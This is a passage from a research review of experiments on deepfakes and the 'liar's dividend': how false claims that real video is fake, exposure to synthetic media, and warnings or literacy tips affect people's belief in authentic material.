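Study 3 did not test silence, so apologizing and staying silent can be compared only roughly, across studies with different samples. An uncertainty claim did better than silence by an average of 0.17 in the other studies, and better than an apology by 0.10 in Study 3. For offensive remarks reported in text, apologizing therefore seems to have done no worse than silence, and perhaps slightly better. This comparison helps in judging a later experiment in which an apology was the only alternative to a denial.

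### Denials of video evidence

Schiff and colleagues found the smallest effects for video. In Study 1, a politician who called the clip a deepfake gained nothing measurable from either strategy. The researchers had expected people to find video harder to dismiss than text, but not that the denial would fail completely. In Study 4, rallying worked against video, but uncertainty again did not.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two studies. Study 4 took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and its participants came from a different survey platform, Prolific. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, the researchers suggest that false claims may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. The two studies cannot show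 whether awareness, the election or the sample caused the change.

Part of the gap between text and video may also come from the wording of the denials. A politician responding to a transcript only had to say that the story was untrue, while one responding to a clip had to say that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate and perhaps less believable accusation.

The analysis plan that Schiff and colleagues published before collecting data treated the two strategies as one, but they later separated them on reviewers' advice. The *Supporting Material* gives results for Study 4 with the strategies combined, using an index that leaves out donations. On that index, a false denial raised support by 0.23 standard deviations after text and 0.11 after video, and both effects are statistically significant. By late 2022, lying about a video may therefore have raised support a little under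 half as much as lying about a written report. This supports a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that such lies are "largely ineffective" against video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), came to a more worrying conclusion. They thought the earlier result might be out of date, and noted that about half of the earlier videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which could have made them harder to deny. In early 2024 they showed German participants one of two genuine clips of American state legislators slurring their speech, one a Republican from Texas and the other a Democrat from Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician either called the video a deepfake (the uncertainty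 strategy) or apologized.

After 44 people were excluded for answering carelessly, the final sample was 182 people, nearly two thirds of them students. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, then judged the video from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated).

| Average rating | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas video | 4.39 | 2.97 |
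| Leadership, Connecticut video | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Texas | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Connecticut | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The politician's response had a large effect on judgements of leadership and on whether people mistook the video for a fake. After setting aside differences between the two videos, it explained 22% of the variation in leadership judgements and 11% of the variation in mistaking the video for a fake (partial eta squared of 0.22 and 0.11). The leadership gap was about one standard deviation, ten times the gap that Schiff and colleagues found between an uncertainty claim and an apology after text scandals.

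Much of that difference may come from the apology. No politician in the German experiment stayed silent, so the results cannot separate how much lying helped from how much apologizing hurt. If a silent politician in the Texas video would have scored 3.9, lying raised the score by about 0.5 points and apologizing lowered it by about 0.9. If a silent politician would have scored 3.0, lying accounts for nearly the whole gap. Apologizing could easily do more harm here than in Study 3, because an apology for an offensive remark can show decency, while an apology for slurred speech at work confirms the behavior that makes someone look unfit to lead.

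Grohmann and colleagues compared falsely calling a video fake with apologizing because, before deepfakes, a politician caught on video could do little except apologize. This comparison is a fair test of whether lying now works better than admitting fault. They agree that future experiments should include a politician who says nothing.

Their own analysis of how the lie worked also suggests that doubt about the video was a small part of the story. The total effect on leadership was 1.22 points. Only 0.20 of those points, about a sixth, ran through the belief that the video was fake. The other five sixths could reflect the cost of apologizing, or a liking for politicians who fight back. (A single question about manipulation is a rough measure, which may make the first share look too small.)

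Participants were unsure whether genuine footage was real even when the politician had admitted everything. After an apology, they rated the Texas video 4.09 on average, almost exactly "undecided". They had just read a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspicious, and they were judging slurred speech in a foreign language from politicians they did not know. American voters might have been harder to fool about their own representatives, or easier to fool if they already liked them.

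Party loyalty can make people doubt a real video even without a denial. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger report that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the clip showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A denial may add little to the doubt these viewers already have.

The German data from early 2024 appear to be the newest on false denials of video. No published experiment seems to have tested people who are used to the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Participants in such an experiment would still watch genuine clips, but they would have seen far more convincing fakes than the Americans tested in 2021, so they might find a deepfake claim more plausible. The weak results for video are therefore a poor guide to how well a false denial would work today.

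### Support without disbelief, and disbelief without a change of mind

The simplest explanation of the liar's dividend, also used in the Bayesian model of denials, is that a denial makes guilt seem less likely. The American experiments only partly support this explanation. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, false denials had no significant effect on whether participants believed the scandal, even where they clearly increased support for the politician.

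The wording of the question may have been at fault. When participants were asked after a denial whether they believed "the story about the politician", this could have meant either the scandal or the politician's version. In Study 5, with 2,838 participants, Schiff and colleagues instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it.

| Did the politician really say it? | Silence | Uncertainty claim | Rallying claim |
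|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| Unsure | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| No | 25% | 29% | 28% |

Both denials lowered belief by about 0.15 standard deviations. Among the people who stopped believing, more became unsure than became convinced that the politician was innocent. This may be enough for a politician, because people who are unsure have a reason to withhold judgement.

Schiff and colleagues urge caution about this result because it depends on one version of the question. In Study 2, 42% of participants who believed the politician's claim that the story was false said it had affected their support, compared with 8% of those who did not believe it. Puzzlingly, believing the claim did not correlate with disbelieving the scandal. Some participants may have misread the question, answered inconsistently, or expressed loyalty rather than belief. A politician who denies a story can look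 strong or appear to share voters' dislike of the news media, and either could raise support among people who know the remark was real.

Hameleers and Marquart found the opposite combination in the Netherlands, where people trusted a genuine video less but didn't change their minds about its subject. They showed 788 people a real clip of Frans Timmermans of the European Commission presenting the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. Some participants then read a false fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the "climate lobby" had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

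Both accusations made the video less credible. In an earlier trial of the materials with 108 people, its average credibility on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.37 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. The main experiment also found no significant difference between the effects of the two accusations. Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe (3.30 in the trial, against 4.04 for the accusation of inaccuracy), but it lowered the video's credibility about as much. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may be enough to trigger suspicion, even one that people do not fully accept.

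Three days later, participants who had read either false fact-check still rated the video as less credible than a group that had read none. Other participants first read the accusation when they returned, and it lowered the video's credibility at least as much as an immediate one. A false accusation can therefore work even after people have had time to absorb the video. However, two groups that had seen exactly the same material in the first round also gave significantly different ratings, so some of the variation between groups was chance and the size of these effects is uncertain.

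Support for the Green Deal did not change in either round. Opinions on climate policy were probably too settled for one clip to change them, since how urgent people considered climate change already predicted their support very closely. Those who considered it urgent lost the most trust in the video, perhaps because the others had never trusted it much, but their support for the policy did not depend on Timmermans having said these words.

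The Dutch experiment does not strictly test the liar's dividend, because the video contained nothing shameful and the accusation came from a supposedly neutral fact-checker rather than from the person on screen. Audiences might discount a politician's self-serving denial more heavily. Still, comparing it with the American results shows that a lie about evidence can change what people think of a politician without clearly changing what they think happened, or discredit a recording without changing any opinion that matters. Doubt about a recording should matter most when a judgement depends on that recording alone, as it would if a leaked video were the only proof of a crime.

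### Spread beyond the case

Schiff and colleagues expected false denials to reduce trust in the media as well as belief in a particular story. They found no significant effect on trust in Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5. One possible reason is that trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants whose politician stayed silent said they trusted the media.

In Study 3, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after an uncertainty claim than after an apology, and 0.09 lower after a plain denial than after an apology. But an apology confirms that the journalists were right, so it may have raised trust while the denials left it unchanged. The null results in the comparisons with silence fit that explanation.

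Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect on trust in the media, although participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20). It is unclear whether doubting the clip made them more cynical or whether people who already distrusted journalists were more likely to call it fake.

However, a general question about trust in the media is an imprecise measure of generalized disbelief, because people can distrust news organizations and still believe what they see in a video. A more direct test would be to show participants a false denial of one recording and then ask whether a second, unrelated recording is real. None of these experiments did that. Participants in Study 2 learned of a second scandal but reported only whether they would support the politician.

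Participants also heard each denial once, usually straight after the evidence and with nobody to contradict it. Outside an experiment, a reporter might produce the full tape or a witness might come forward. In Study 2, Schiff and colleagues tested a similar rebuttal by showing one group a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organization confirming that the politician had made the comments. The gain from lying, 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, disappeared. That gain was barely detectable, so the result is weak evidence on whether a fact-check could undo a larger one. The researchers add that real politicians tend to answer back and may drown out the correction.

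Fact-checks may also help politicians who are telling the truth. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not, and fact-checks by journalists could reduce the harm. In the false-denial experiments, by contrast, every politician who denied the evidence was lying, so those experiments cannot show whether audiences treat honest and dishonest denials differently.

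No one tested whether the liar's dividend shrinks with overuse, either. Testing this would mean showing people a series of denials and telling them after each one whether the politician had lied.

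## Experiments on seeing synthetic media and then judging real material

A false denial gives viewers a reason to doubt one recording, but Chesney and Citron worried more broadly that people who know about fakes will doubt authentic material without being prompted. A direct test would show synthetic clips to one randomly chosen group and authentic clips to another, then ask both groups to judge new authentic items. Few researchers have run this test, and others have asked only about general attitudes, such as trust in the news.

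### Trust in the media after a deepfake

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran the first experiment on the subject, with 2,005 people in the United Kingdom. They used a video BuzzFeed made in 2018 as a warning, in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump an insulting name. Partway through, the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. One group saw the whole video, and two other groups saw short clips that left out the revelation. All three groups then said whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. Vaccari and Chadwick summarized the experiment for the political science site Good Authority.

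| Answer | 4-second cut | 26-second cut | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (deceived) | 14.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Don't know (uncertain) | 35.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

The shortened versions deceived no more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure. Because viewers were randomly assigned to a version, the revelation must have caused the difference. However, they were unsure about a fake clip, so they were not misjudging real material.

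Vaccari and Chadwick also found that people who were uncertain trusted news on social media less than people who were not, even after controlling for their trust before the experiment. They summarize this as "Deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media", which is a stronger claim than the design supports, because the experiment randomized which video people saw but not who became uncertain. Someone who answers "don't know" may be cautious by temperament or may have found the whole survey suspicious, and either could also lower the trust they report afterward. Measuring trust beforehand accounts for existing differences in trust, but not for differences in how people react to a strange video.

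The effects are also tiny. The short cuts raised uncertainty by about 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain people scored 0.175 lower on a four-step trust scale. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.015 of a step through uncertainty. Overall, people who saw the short cuts were only about 0.01 of a step less trusting than those who saw the full video, which is well within chance, so the randomized comparison shows no loss of trust. Every group watched a deepfake, so the experiment could not show how seeing one compares with seeing none.

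In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) gave 951 people in Germany either authentic news material or a deepfake, in the form of audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They measured how credible people found audio-visual media, and how well people thought they could tell real from fake, before and after revealing the deception. Credibility fell after the reveal among people who had received a deepfake in any of the three formats, but not among those who had received authentic material.

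This is better evidence of a causal effect, but the cause was learning about the deception as well as seeing the deepfake. Someone who scrolls past a convincing fake and never finds out it was fake has no new reason to distrust anything. The study also used a general measure rather than testing belief in any particular clip.

Timing may explain why a revelation reduced uncertainty in Britain but reduced credibility in Germany. BuzzFeed's video includes the revelation, while the German participants learned only afterwards that researchers had fooled them.

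People became less confident that they could tell real from fake, even when they had seen only authentic material. The survey's questions about fakery were probably enough to prompt this doubt, as Levine would expect.

### Suspicion of particular real items

The last of five experiments in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) came close to the direct test. The researchers showed 200 people ten short political speeches each, drawn from a set in which half were real and half fabricated. The speeches featured Trump or Joe Biden and appeared as text, audio, silent video or video with sound. The instructions did not mention fakes. Participants wrote down what came to mind, and three of the researchers later marked the answers that suggested a speech might be fabricated.

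Everyone also watched one blatant deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses transform, and was randomly assigned to see it before or after the speeches. People who saw it first expressed suspicion of real speeches 6.3 percentage points more often (p = 0.001) and of fabricated speeches 7.4 points more often, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

A rise of 6.3 percentage points is large compared with the usual rate of false suspicion. Across the experiment, participants expressed suspicion about 4.8% of real transcripts, 6% of real videos with sound and 8.6% of real audio clips. These averages include the people who saw the blatant fake first, so seeing it probably at least doubled the rate. Most participants still expressed no suspicion about most real speeches, although some may have had doubts they did not write down.

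Groh and colleagues call the added suspicion slight and treat it as support for teaching people about manipulation. But if 5% of items are fake, the share Acerbi and colleagues assumed for misinformation in the news, then out of 1,000 items people would suspect about four more fakes and 60 more real items. That ratio is poor, even though voicing a suspicion is milder than rejecting something outright.

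Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested a situation closer to a modern social media feed. One group watched realistic videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The AI-video group reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their judgements, a more disrupted sense of what was real, and less social connectedness. Because these participants were told which videos were AI-generated, the effect does not depend on discovering a deception, as the German participants did.

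With only 100 participants, however, the experiment would often have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate its size. The later videos were all authentic, which makes them a good test of doubt about real material but leaves open whether the AI videos made people warier of everything or worse at telling real from fake. Some of the doubt may also have been reasonable, because people who have just watched several AI videos in a laboratory have grounds to expect more. They might not expect the same outside the laboratory.

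### When most of the items are fake

If seeing fakes makes people doubt real material, seeing more fakes should increase that doubt. Groh and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 1,006 people, who each judged 20 speeches as real or fabricated. For some participants 4 of the 20 were fabricated, and for others 16 were. Participants did not learn the proportion, or whether their answers were right, until the end.

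The people who saw mostly fakes rejected fewer real speeches than the people who saw few fakes, which is the opposite of generalized disbelief. They were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. Their response bias had shifted towards answering "real", while their ability to tell real speeches from fabricated ones had hardly changed.

Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect most of what they see to be fake, and so are reluctant to keep answering "fake". People may also try to use both answers about equally often. Someone who does this will call some fakes real when 16 of the 20 speeches are fake, and call some real speeches fake when 16 are real. The result shows that seeing many fakes need not make people reject authentic items more often, but it does not prove that heavy exposure makes people more trusting, because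 either habit could hide an increase in suspicion.

Suspicion does not seem to have grown during the session, either. Among people who saw 16 fakes, accuracy did not change from the first speech to the last. It should have risen if they had become more inclined to answer "fake", because that answer was usually right.

This experiment and the one with the morphing face differ in whether participants were thinking about fakes at the start. The people who judged 20 speeches knew from the first screen that some might be fabricated, so another fake gave them little new reason for suspicion. The people who wrote down whatever came to mind had no such prompt, and one blatant fake made them consider the possibility. Both results fit Levine's account, in which a single trigger is enough to end the truth default. They fit less well with the rival theory that belief is a guess based on experience, since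 people who had just encountered 16 fakes had the best reason to guess "fake". But without feedback they may not have realized how many there were, as participants judged only 74% of the speeches correctly even when they appeared as video with sound.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, people often doubted real clips that embarrassed their own party, which exposure to fakes cannot explain. Groh and colleagues reused six of the real clips from that research, and their participants recognized them as real 85% of the time. Of all the real videos they tested, participants most often rejected one of Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, near an open microphone. Recordings that catch politicians off guard tend to be the least polished and the most revealing, so people may disbelieve real recordings most often when doing so is most harmful.

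The same research gives another reason to doubt that convincing fakes must ruin belief in video. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals had happened, but false headlines and audio recordings were just as convincing. False headlines have always been easy to write, and people still believe much of what they read.

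### Altered faces in video calls

Synthetic media also appear in ordinary video calls, where software can smooth a speaker's skin, replace the background or substitute an animated avatar. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) measured how such changes affect trust in the speaker, using two experiments with 2,000 Americans. Participants watched six clips, each about 40 seconds long, of people telling a story about someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. The researchers had run the clips through Microsoft Teams, where they retouched some, replaced the speaker with an avatar in others and left the rest unaltered.

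In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of clip. In the second, each saw two clips of each kind in random order. The trust scale runs from 0 (not at all trustworthy) to 1 (extremely trustworthy).

| Kind of clip | Trust, one kind only | Trust, mixed | Judged truthful, one kind only | Judged truthful, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.51 | 0.50 | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Retouched | 0.50 | 0.48 | 58.1% | 57.6% |
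| Avatar | 0.49 | 0.42 | 61.5% | 57.7% |

People had less trust in speakers who used avatars, and much less in the mixed experiment, where other speakers showed their real faces. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars". In the mixed experiment, participants were also less confident in their judgements of retouched speakers and avatars. But they did not accuse these speakers of lying significantly more often.

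Participants' ability to detect lies did not change either, with accuracy between 51% and 54% for every kind of clip, barely better than guessing. This fits poorly with theories that liars give themselves away through their faces, because an avatar hides most of the face. Participants who judged an avatar reported paying less attention to gaze (17%, against 42% for unaltered clips) and more to how fluently the person spoke (52% against 33%), but their accuracy was similar. The experiments could not reliably detect changes smaller than about three to five percentage points, so they may have missed a small gain or loss.

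The top row of the table matters most for generalized disbelief because it shows whether seeing altered faces made people warier of unaltered speakers. In the mixed experiment, participants distrusted only the speakers whose pictures software had visibly changed. The unaltered speakers scored 0.50 for trust instead of 0.51, a difference that could easily be chance, and participants believed them just as often.

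The test was mild. Because the clips appeared in random order, about one in five ratings of an unaltered speaker came before the participant had seen any altered clip. Participants also judged whether the speaker was honest rather than whether the recording was authentic, and most people who think a video is real still have to decide whether to believe the speaker.

Avatars are also easy to recognize, which may be why the distrust did not spread. Someone who can see which speakers are synthetic has no reason to suspect the rest, whereas Wolf and colleagues' participants had watched AI videos that closely resembled real ones. The morphing face does not fit this explanation well, because nearly everyone recognized it as fake and it still raised suspicion of real speeches. Perhaps watching a face change shape showed people what software can do to any video, which they would not learn from seeing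 that somebody chose to use an avatar in a meeting.

### Newer generators and longer exposure

Most of these fakes are now old. Groh and colleagues made their later ones with 2023 tools, and Vaccari and Chadwick's dates from 2018. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) used newer generators, including Google's Veo 3, to make 18 clips and mixed them with 18 real ones. The clips imitated historical footage, film and other media, and scenes of nature. Participants judged 60% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

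Improved generators may not account for the whole gap between 60% and the 74% that Groh and colleagues found, because political speeches by two of the most familiar men in the world are probably easier to judge than footage of a forest. If viewers today really are closer to guessing, this could either reduce or increase doubt about authentic material. A fake that goes unnoticed gives people no reason for doubt, but once they learn that they cannot spot fakes, they can no longer rely on a real video's appearance to reassure them that it is real.

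Researchers measuring this effect will need real and synthetic clips that match, or they may mistake a reaction to odd content for a reaction to AI. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of overconfidence in spotting AI videos and willingness to share them, shows how to do this. Its researchers chose human-made clips with the same subjects, actions and visual style as their AI clips, including shaky footage of a hurricane through a car windscreen. They also trimmed the clips to similar lengths and removed the sound.

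A harder problem is finding people whom synthetic media have not already affected. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eyes and found that their gaze depended on what they expected, with no significant difference between real and AI-generated videos. When viewers had to decide whether a video was AI-generated, they searched it for anomalies that would confirm their suspicions. The researchers infer that people watch differently once they know that videos can be fake. If so, a control group in 2026 already has much of the wariness that showing people AI videos is meant to produce, and comparing it with a group that has just watched them will understate the total effect of synthetic media.

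People who spend a lot of time with AI videos may start to doubt other things too. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of Sora, OpenAI's video platform, who often doubted that other commenters were real people. Some became suspicious when strangers argued about religion under a video of an AI cat. These users had chosen a platform full of synthetic video, and bots may well have written some of the comments, so their doubts may have been reasonable. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the videos caused these doubts.

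Very few studies have measured how long such effects last. All the randomized results above come from a single sitting, often with questions asked minutes after exposure. In a longer experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes made participants think worse of the politicians in them, but this effect had largely faded by the end of a week.

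A deepfake's effect on people's opinion of a politician may fade at a different speed from its effect on their readiness to believe genuine footage. If doubt about real videos also fades within days, a single deepfake shown in a laboratory does little lasting damage. But people who use social media see new synthetic videos every day, so their doubt may never have time to fade.

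## Experiments on warning people about synthetic media

Chesney and Citron's forecast applies even to people who have heard about deepfakes but never watched one. Americans had heard a lot about them by 2021. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) report that a rough search of the country's five most popular news sites found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, about five in eight of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". They also ran two experiments to test how this kind of talk affects belief in a real video.

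### A warning above a video

For the first experiment, an actor played a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The researchers made a deepfake of the same speech by training software on other footage of the actor and laying the resulting face over his own. Each of 1,396 participants watched one of the two versions. About half saw a warning above the video, which said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that software could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not say that this clip was fake.

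At the end, participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The second experiment used the same warning and question with a genuine clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney.

| Clip | Rise in "this is a deepfake" rating after the warning | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | 0.50 | 0.3 |
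| Real video of the invented politician | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Real video of Romney | 0.26 | 0.2 |

The warning raised suspicion of the real speech at least as much as suspicion of the deepfake (the difference between the two could be chance, with p = 0.19). A warning that helped people detect fakes would have raised suspicion of the deepfake and had little effect on suspicion of real speech. Participants could not tell the two versions apart without the warning either, and it did not explain what to look for. If the researchers had shown only the deepfake, the warning would have seemed to work, because the share of viewers who called it a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%.

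In the first experiment, 4.9% of the people who saw the real video without a warning quit before the end, compared with 1.8% in the other three groups combined. If those who quit were mostly people who suspected a fake, the rest of their group would look too trusting and the warning's effect would be overstated. Ternovski and colleagues had not planned for this, so they used worst-case bounds, which fill in the missing answers with the extremes of the scale. If everyone who left the unwarned group would have answered +3 and everyone who left the warned group −3, the rise of 0.73 would shrink by only about 0.2, because so few people left, and the effect would remain clearly significant.

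The Romney clip came from a 2002 debate in Massachusetts, in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. This was his real position at the time but an unusual one for a Republican, so a viewer might reasonably wonder whether the clip was real. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew his party. Among those who saw the warning, 34.6% called the clip a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. A slightly smaller share of the warned group was unsure, so the warning led more people to reject the clip rather than just making them hesitate.

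The warning also changed what participants believed about Romney. When the researchers later asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, the warning lowered the share who correctly answered "true" by 14.1 percentage points. A politician might therefore be able to disown an old recording without lying about it, just by pointing out that deepfakes exist.

Placing the warning directly above the clip probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life, because people tend to assume that a notice is there for a reason and may suspect that something is wrong with that clip. Someone who reads a newspaper article about deepfakes on Monday and sees a political video on Thursday gets no such cue. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge the short delay between warning and video and the lack of a news source, but add that people outside the laboratory may hear many more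 warnings, often more alarming ones.

### Telling people that a fake is present

A more specific warning might work better. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in the United Kingdom five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only real clips. Two other groups saw a well-made deepfake as the fourth clip, and one of these groups was told beforehand that at least one of the five was a deepfake.

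Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were about as likely to say they had noticed something out of the ordinary (32.9%) as people who saw only real clips (34.1%). In the warned group, 21.6% identified only the deepfake as fake. Everyone else identified at least one genuine clip as fake, and 45% of the group selected more than one clip.

The 21.6% figure understates how well people did at the task. A viewer who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time will get all five right only about 12% of the time. Among participants who chose a single clip, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The phrase "at least one" also encouraged people to name several clips, and their suspicion was reasonable, since one of the five was fake.

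The experiment cannot show how much the warning increased doubt about the real clips, because the researchers asked the unwarned groups about anything unusual rather than about fakes. Lewis and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive. They have stronger evidence that most people who know a fake is present still cannot identify it, so after a general warning they still need someone else to tell them which item is fake.

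Prior awareness seems to be no more useful than a warning. In the two unwarned groups, participants who already knew about deepfakes reported something odd more often, whether or not their set contained the deepfake. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-generated disinformation, likewise reports that people who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20) but hardly more accurate. These are correlations, and suspicious people might simply be more likely to read about fakery.

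### Two-minute videos about generative AI

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separated the warning from the material that people judged. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. The first group watched a video of about two minutes on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation, such as a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. The second watched a similar video about art, in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether each event had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

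People who had watched the disinformation video answered "fake" slightly more often than those who had watched no video (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.019). If people who saw no video call 52% of the items fake, an odds ratio of 1.16 raises that to about 56%, or roughly one extra "fake" answer for every three people. The increase was much the same for genuine and false news.

Tulin and colleagues also calculated d' and c for each person. Their c has the opposite sign to the one used earlier, so it is reversed here to make positive values mean leaning towards "fake". The average c was +0.07 with no video, +0.19 after the art video and +0.22 after the disinformation video. Average d' was 0.12 with no video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, so both groups were barely better than guessing. Neither measure differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.12 for c and 0.73 for d').

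The two analyses give different results partly because they count the evidence differently. Each person gave eight answers, but the odds ratio was calculated as if the more than 7,000 answers all came from different people. A suspicious person tends to say "fake" repeatedly, so the data contain less independent evidence than this calculation assumes. The paper describes no adjustment for this, and without one the p-value of 0.019 is probably too small.

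The comparison of c correctly uses one score per person, but each score is very imprecise because it rests on only four genuine and four false items. It also tests whether any of the three groups differ, which can miss a difference between two of them. The published margins of error suggest that directly comparing the disinformation video with no video would give a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

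The disinformation video probably made people slightly more likely to answer "fake", though the effect could be due to chance. There is no evidence that it helped them tell genuine news from false. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that information about generative AI "decreases believability of news", is stronger than these results support. The art video may have had nearly the same effect or none, so it is unclear whether people react to the danger or just to learning what the software can do.

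Awareness was not always linked to more doubt. Participants who had not heard of generative AI were more likely to call the news fake than those who had. In the experiment with the Tom Cruise clips, by contrast, people who had heard of deepfakes were more doubtful than those who had not.

### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage

Tulin and colleagues build on a larger experiment about misinformation in general. In the autumn of 2022, its researchers showed posts on a mock Facebook page to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts contained a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, the accuracy of three true statements and two the researchers had made up.

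The researchers suspected that the usual forms of these messages make people doubt true information, so they also wrote an alternative to each. The alternative fact-check focused on the claim instead of the politician or outlet behind it. The alternative tips taught people to recognize partisan bias, and the alternative news coverage added that misinformation is less widespread than people often think. The table shows how much each message lowered belief compared with the control group. A dash means no statistically significant change.

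| Message | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, usual | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, alternative | 0.37 | – | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Tips, usual | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips, alternative | – | 0.10 | – | 0.16 |
| News coverage, usual | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.13 |
| News coverage, alternative | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | 0.14 |

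The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims the most relative to belief in true ones. In the United States, the usual version lowered belief in false claims more than three times as much as belief in true ones. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered both about equally there, and in Poland it lowered belief in true claims but had no significant effect on belief in false ones. Both kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to rate true claims above false ones, but no other message did so in the United States or Poland. In Hong Kong, no message significantly affected belief in either kind of claim, perhaps because the participants were younger.

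In almost every case, the researchers could not distinguish the effects of the alternative messages from those of the message they were meant to replace. The differences in wording were subtle, and about a third of participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the message, but the results were similar among those who passed.

Most of the messages left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged, even where people became more doubtful of true statements. Measuring only trust would have missed this added doubt. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, both the gains and the losses had disappeared a week later.

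These were written claims about politics, and the false ones contained no synthetic pictures or video, so the effects may differ in size for deepfakes.

### Tips on how to spot AI-generated images

Warnings that don't tell people what to look for give them little to go on except suspicion, so later trials have tested specific advice. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) showed 1,012 Americans 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated pictures. One group first read three tips about AI images, which were to look for garbled text, a sharp foreground against a blurred background, and abnormal details such as extra fingers. Another group read general tips adapted from Facebook, such as to be sceptical and to notice their emotions.

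| Average belief (0 to 10) | No tips | General tips | AI-image tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with AI images | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Real headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in false and real headlines by about the same amount, so they made people more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart. The specific tips lowered belief in false headlines more than in real ones, and the median d', which measures this ability, rose from 0.25 to 0.40. But the specific tips still lowered belief in real headlines as much as the general tips did.

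*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that training can avoid this loss. It compared five kinds of short training with no training, using 1,112 Americans and then a second, preregistered sample of 561. A set of tips about common flaws, each illustrated with a fake image, worked best.

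| Images judged correctly | No training | Illustrated tips |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, first sample | 61% | 74% |
| Real, first sample | 84% | 80% |
| Fake, second sample | 68% | 81% |
| Real, second sample | 83% | 83% |

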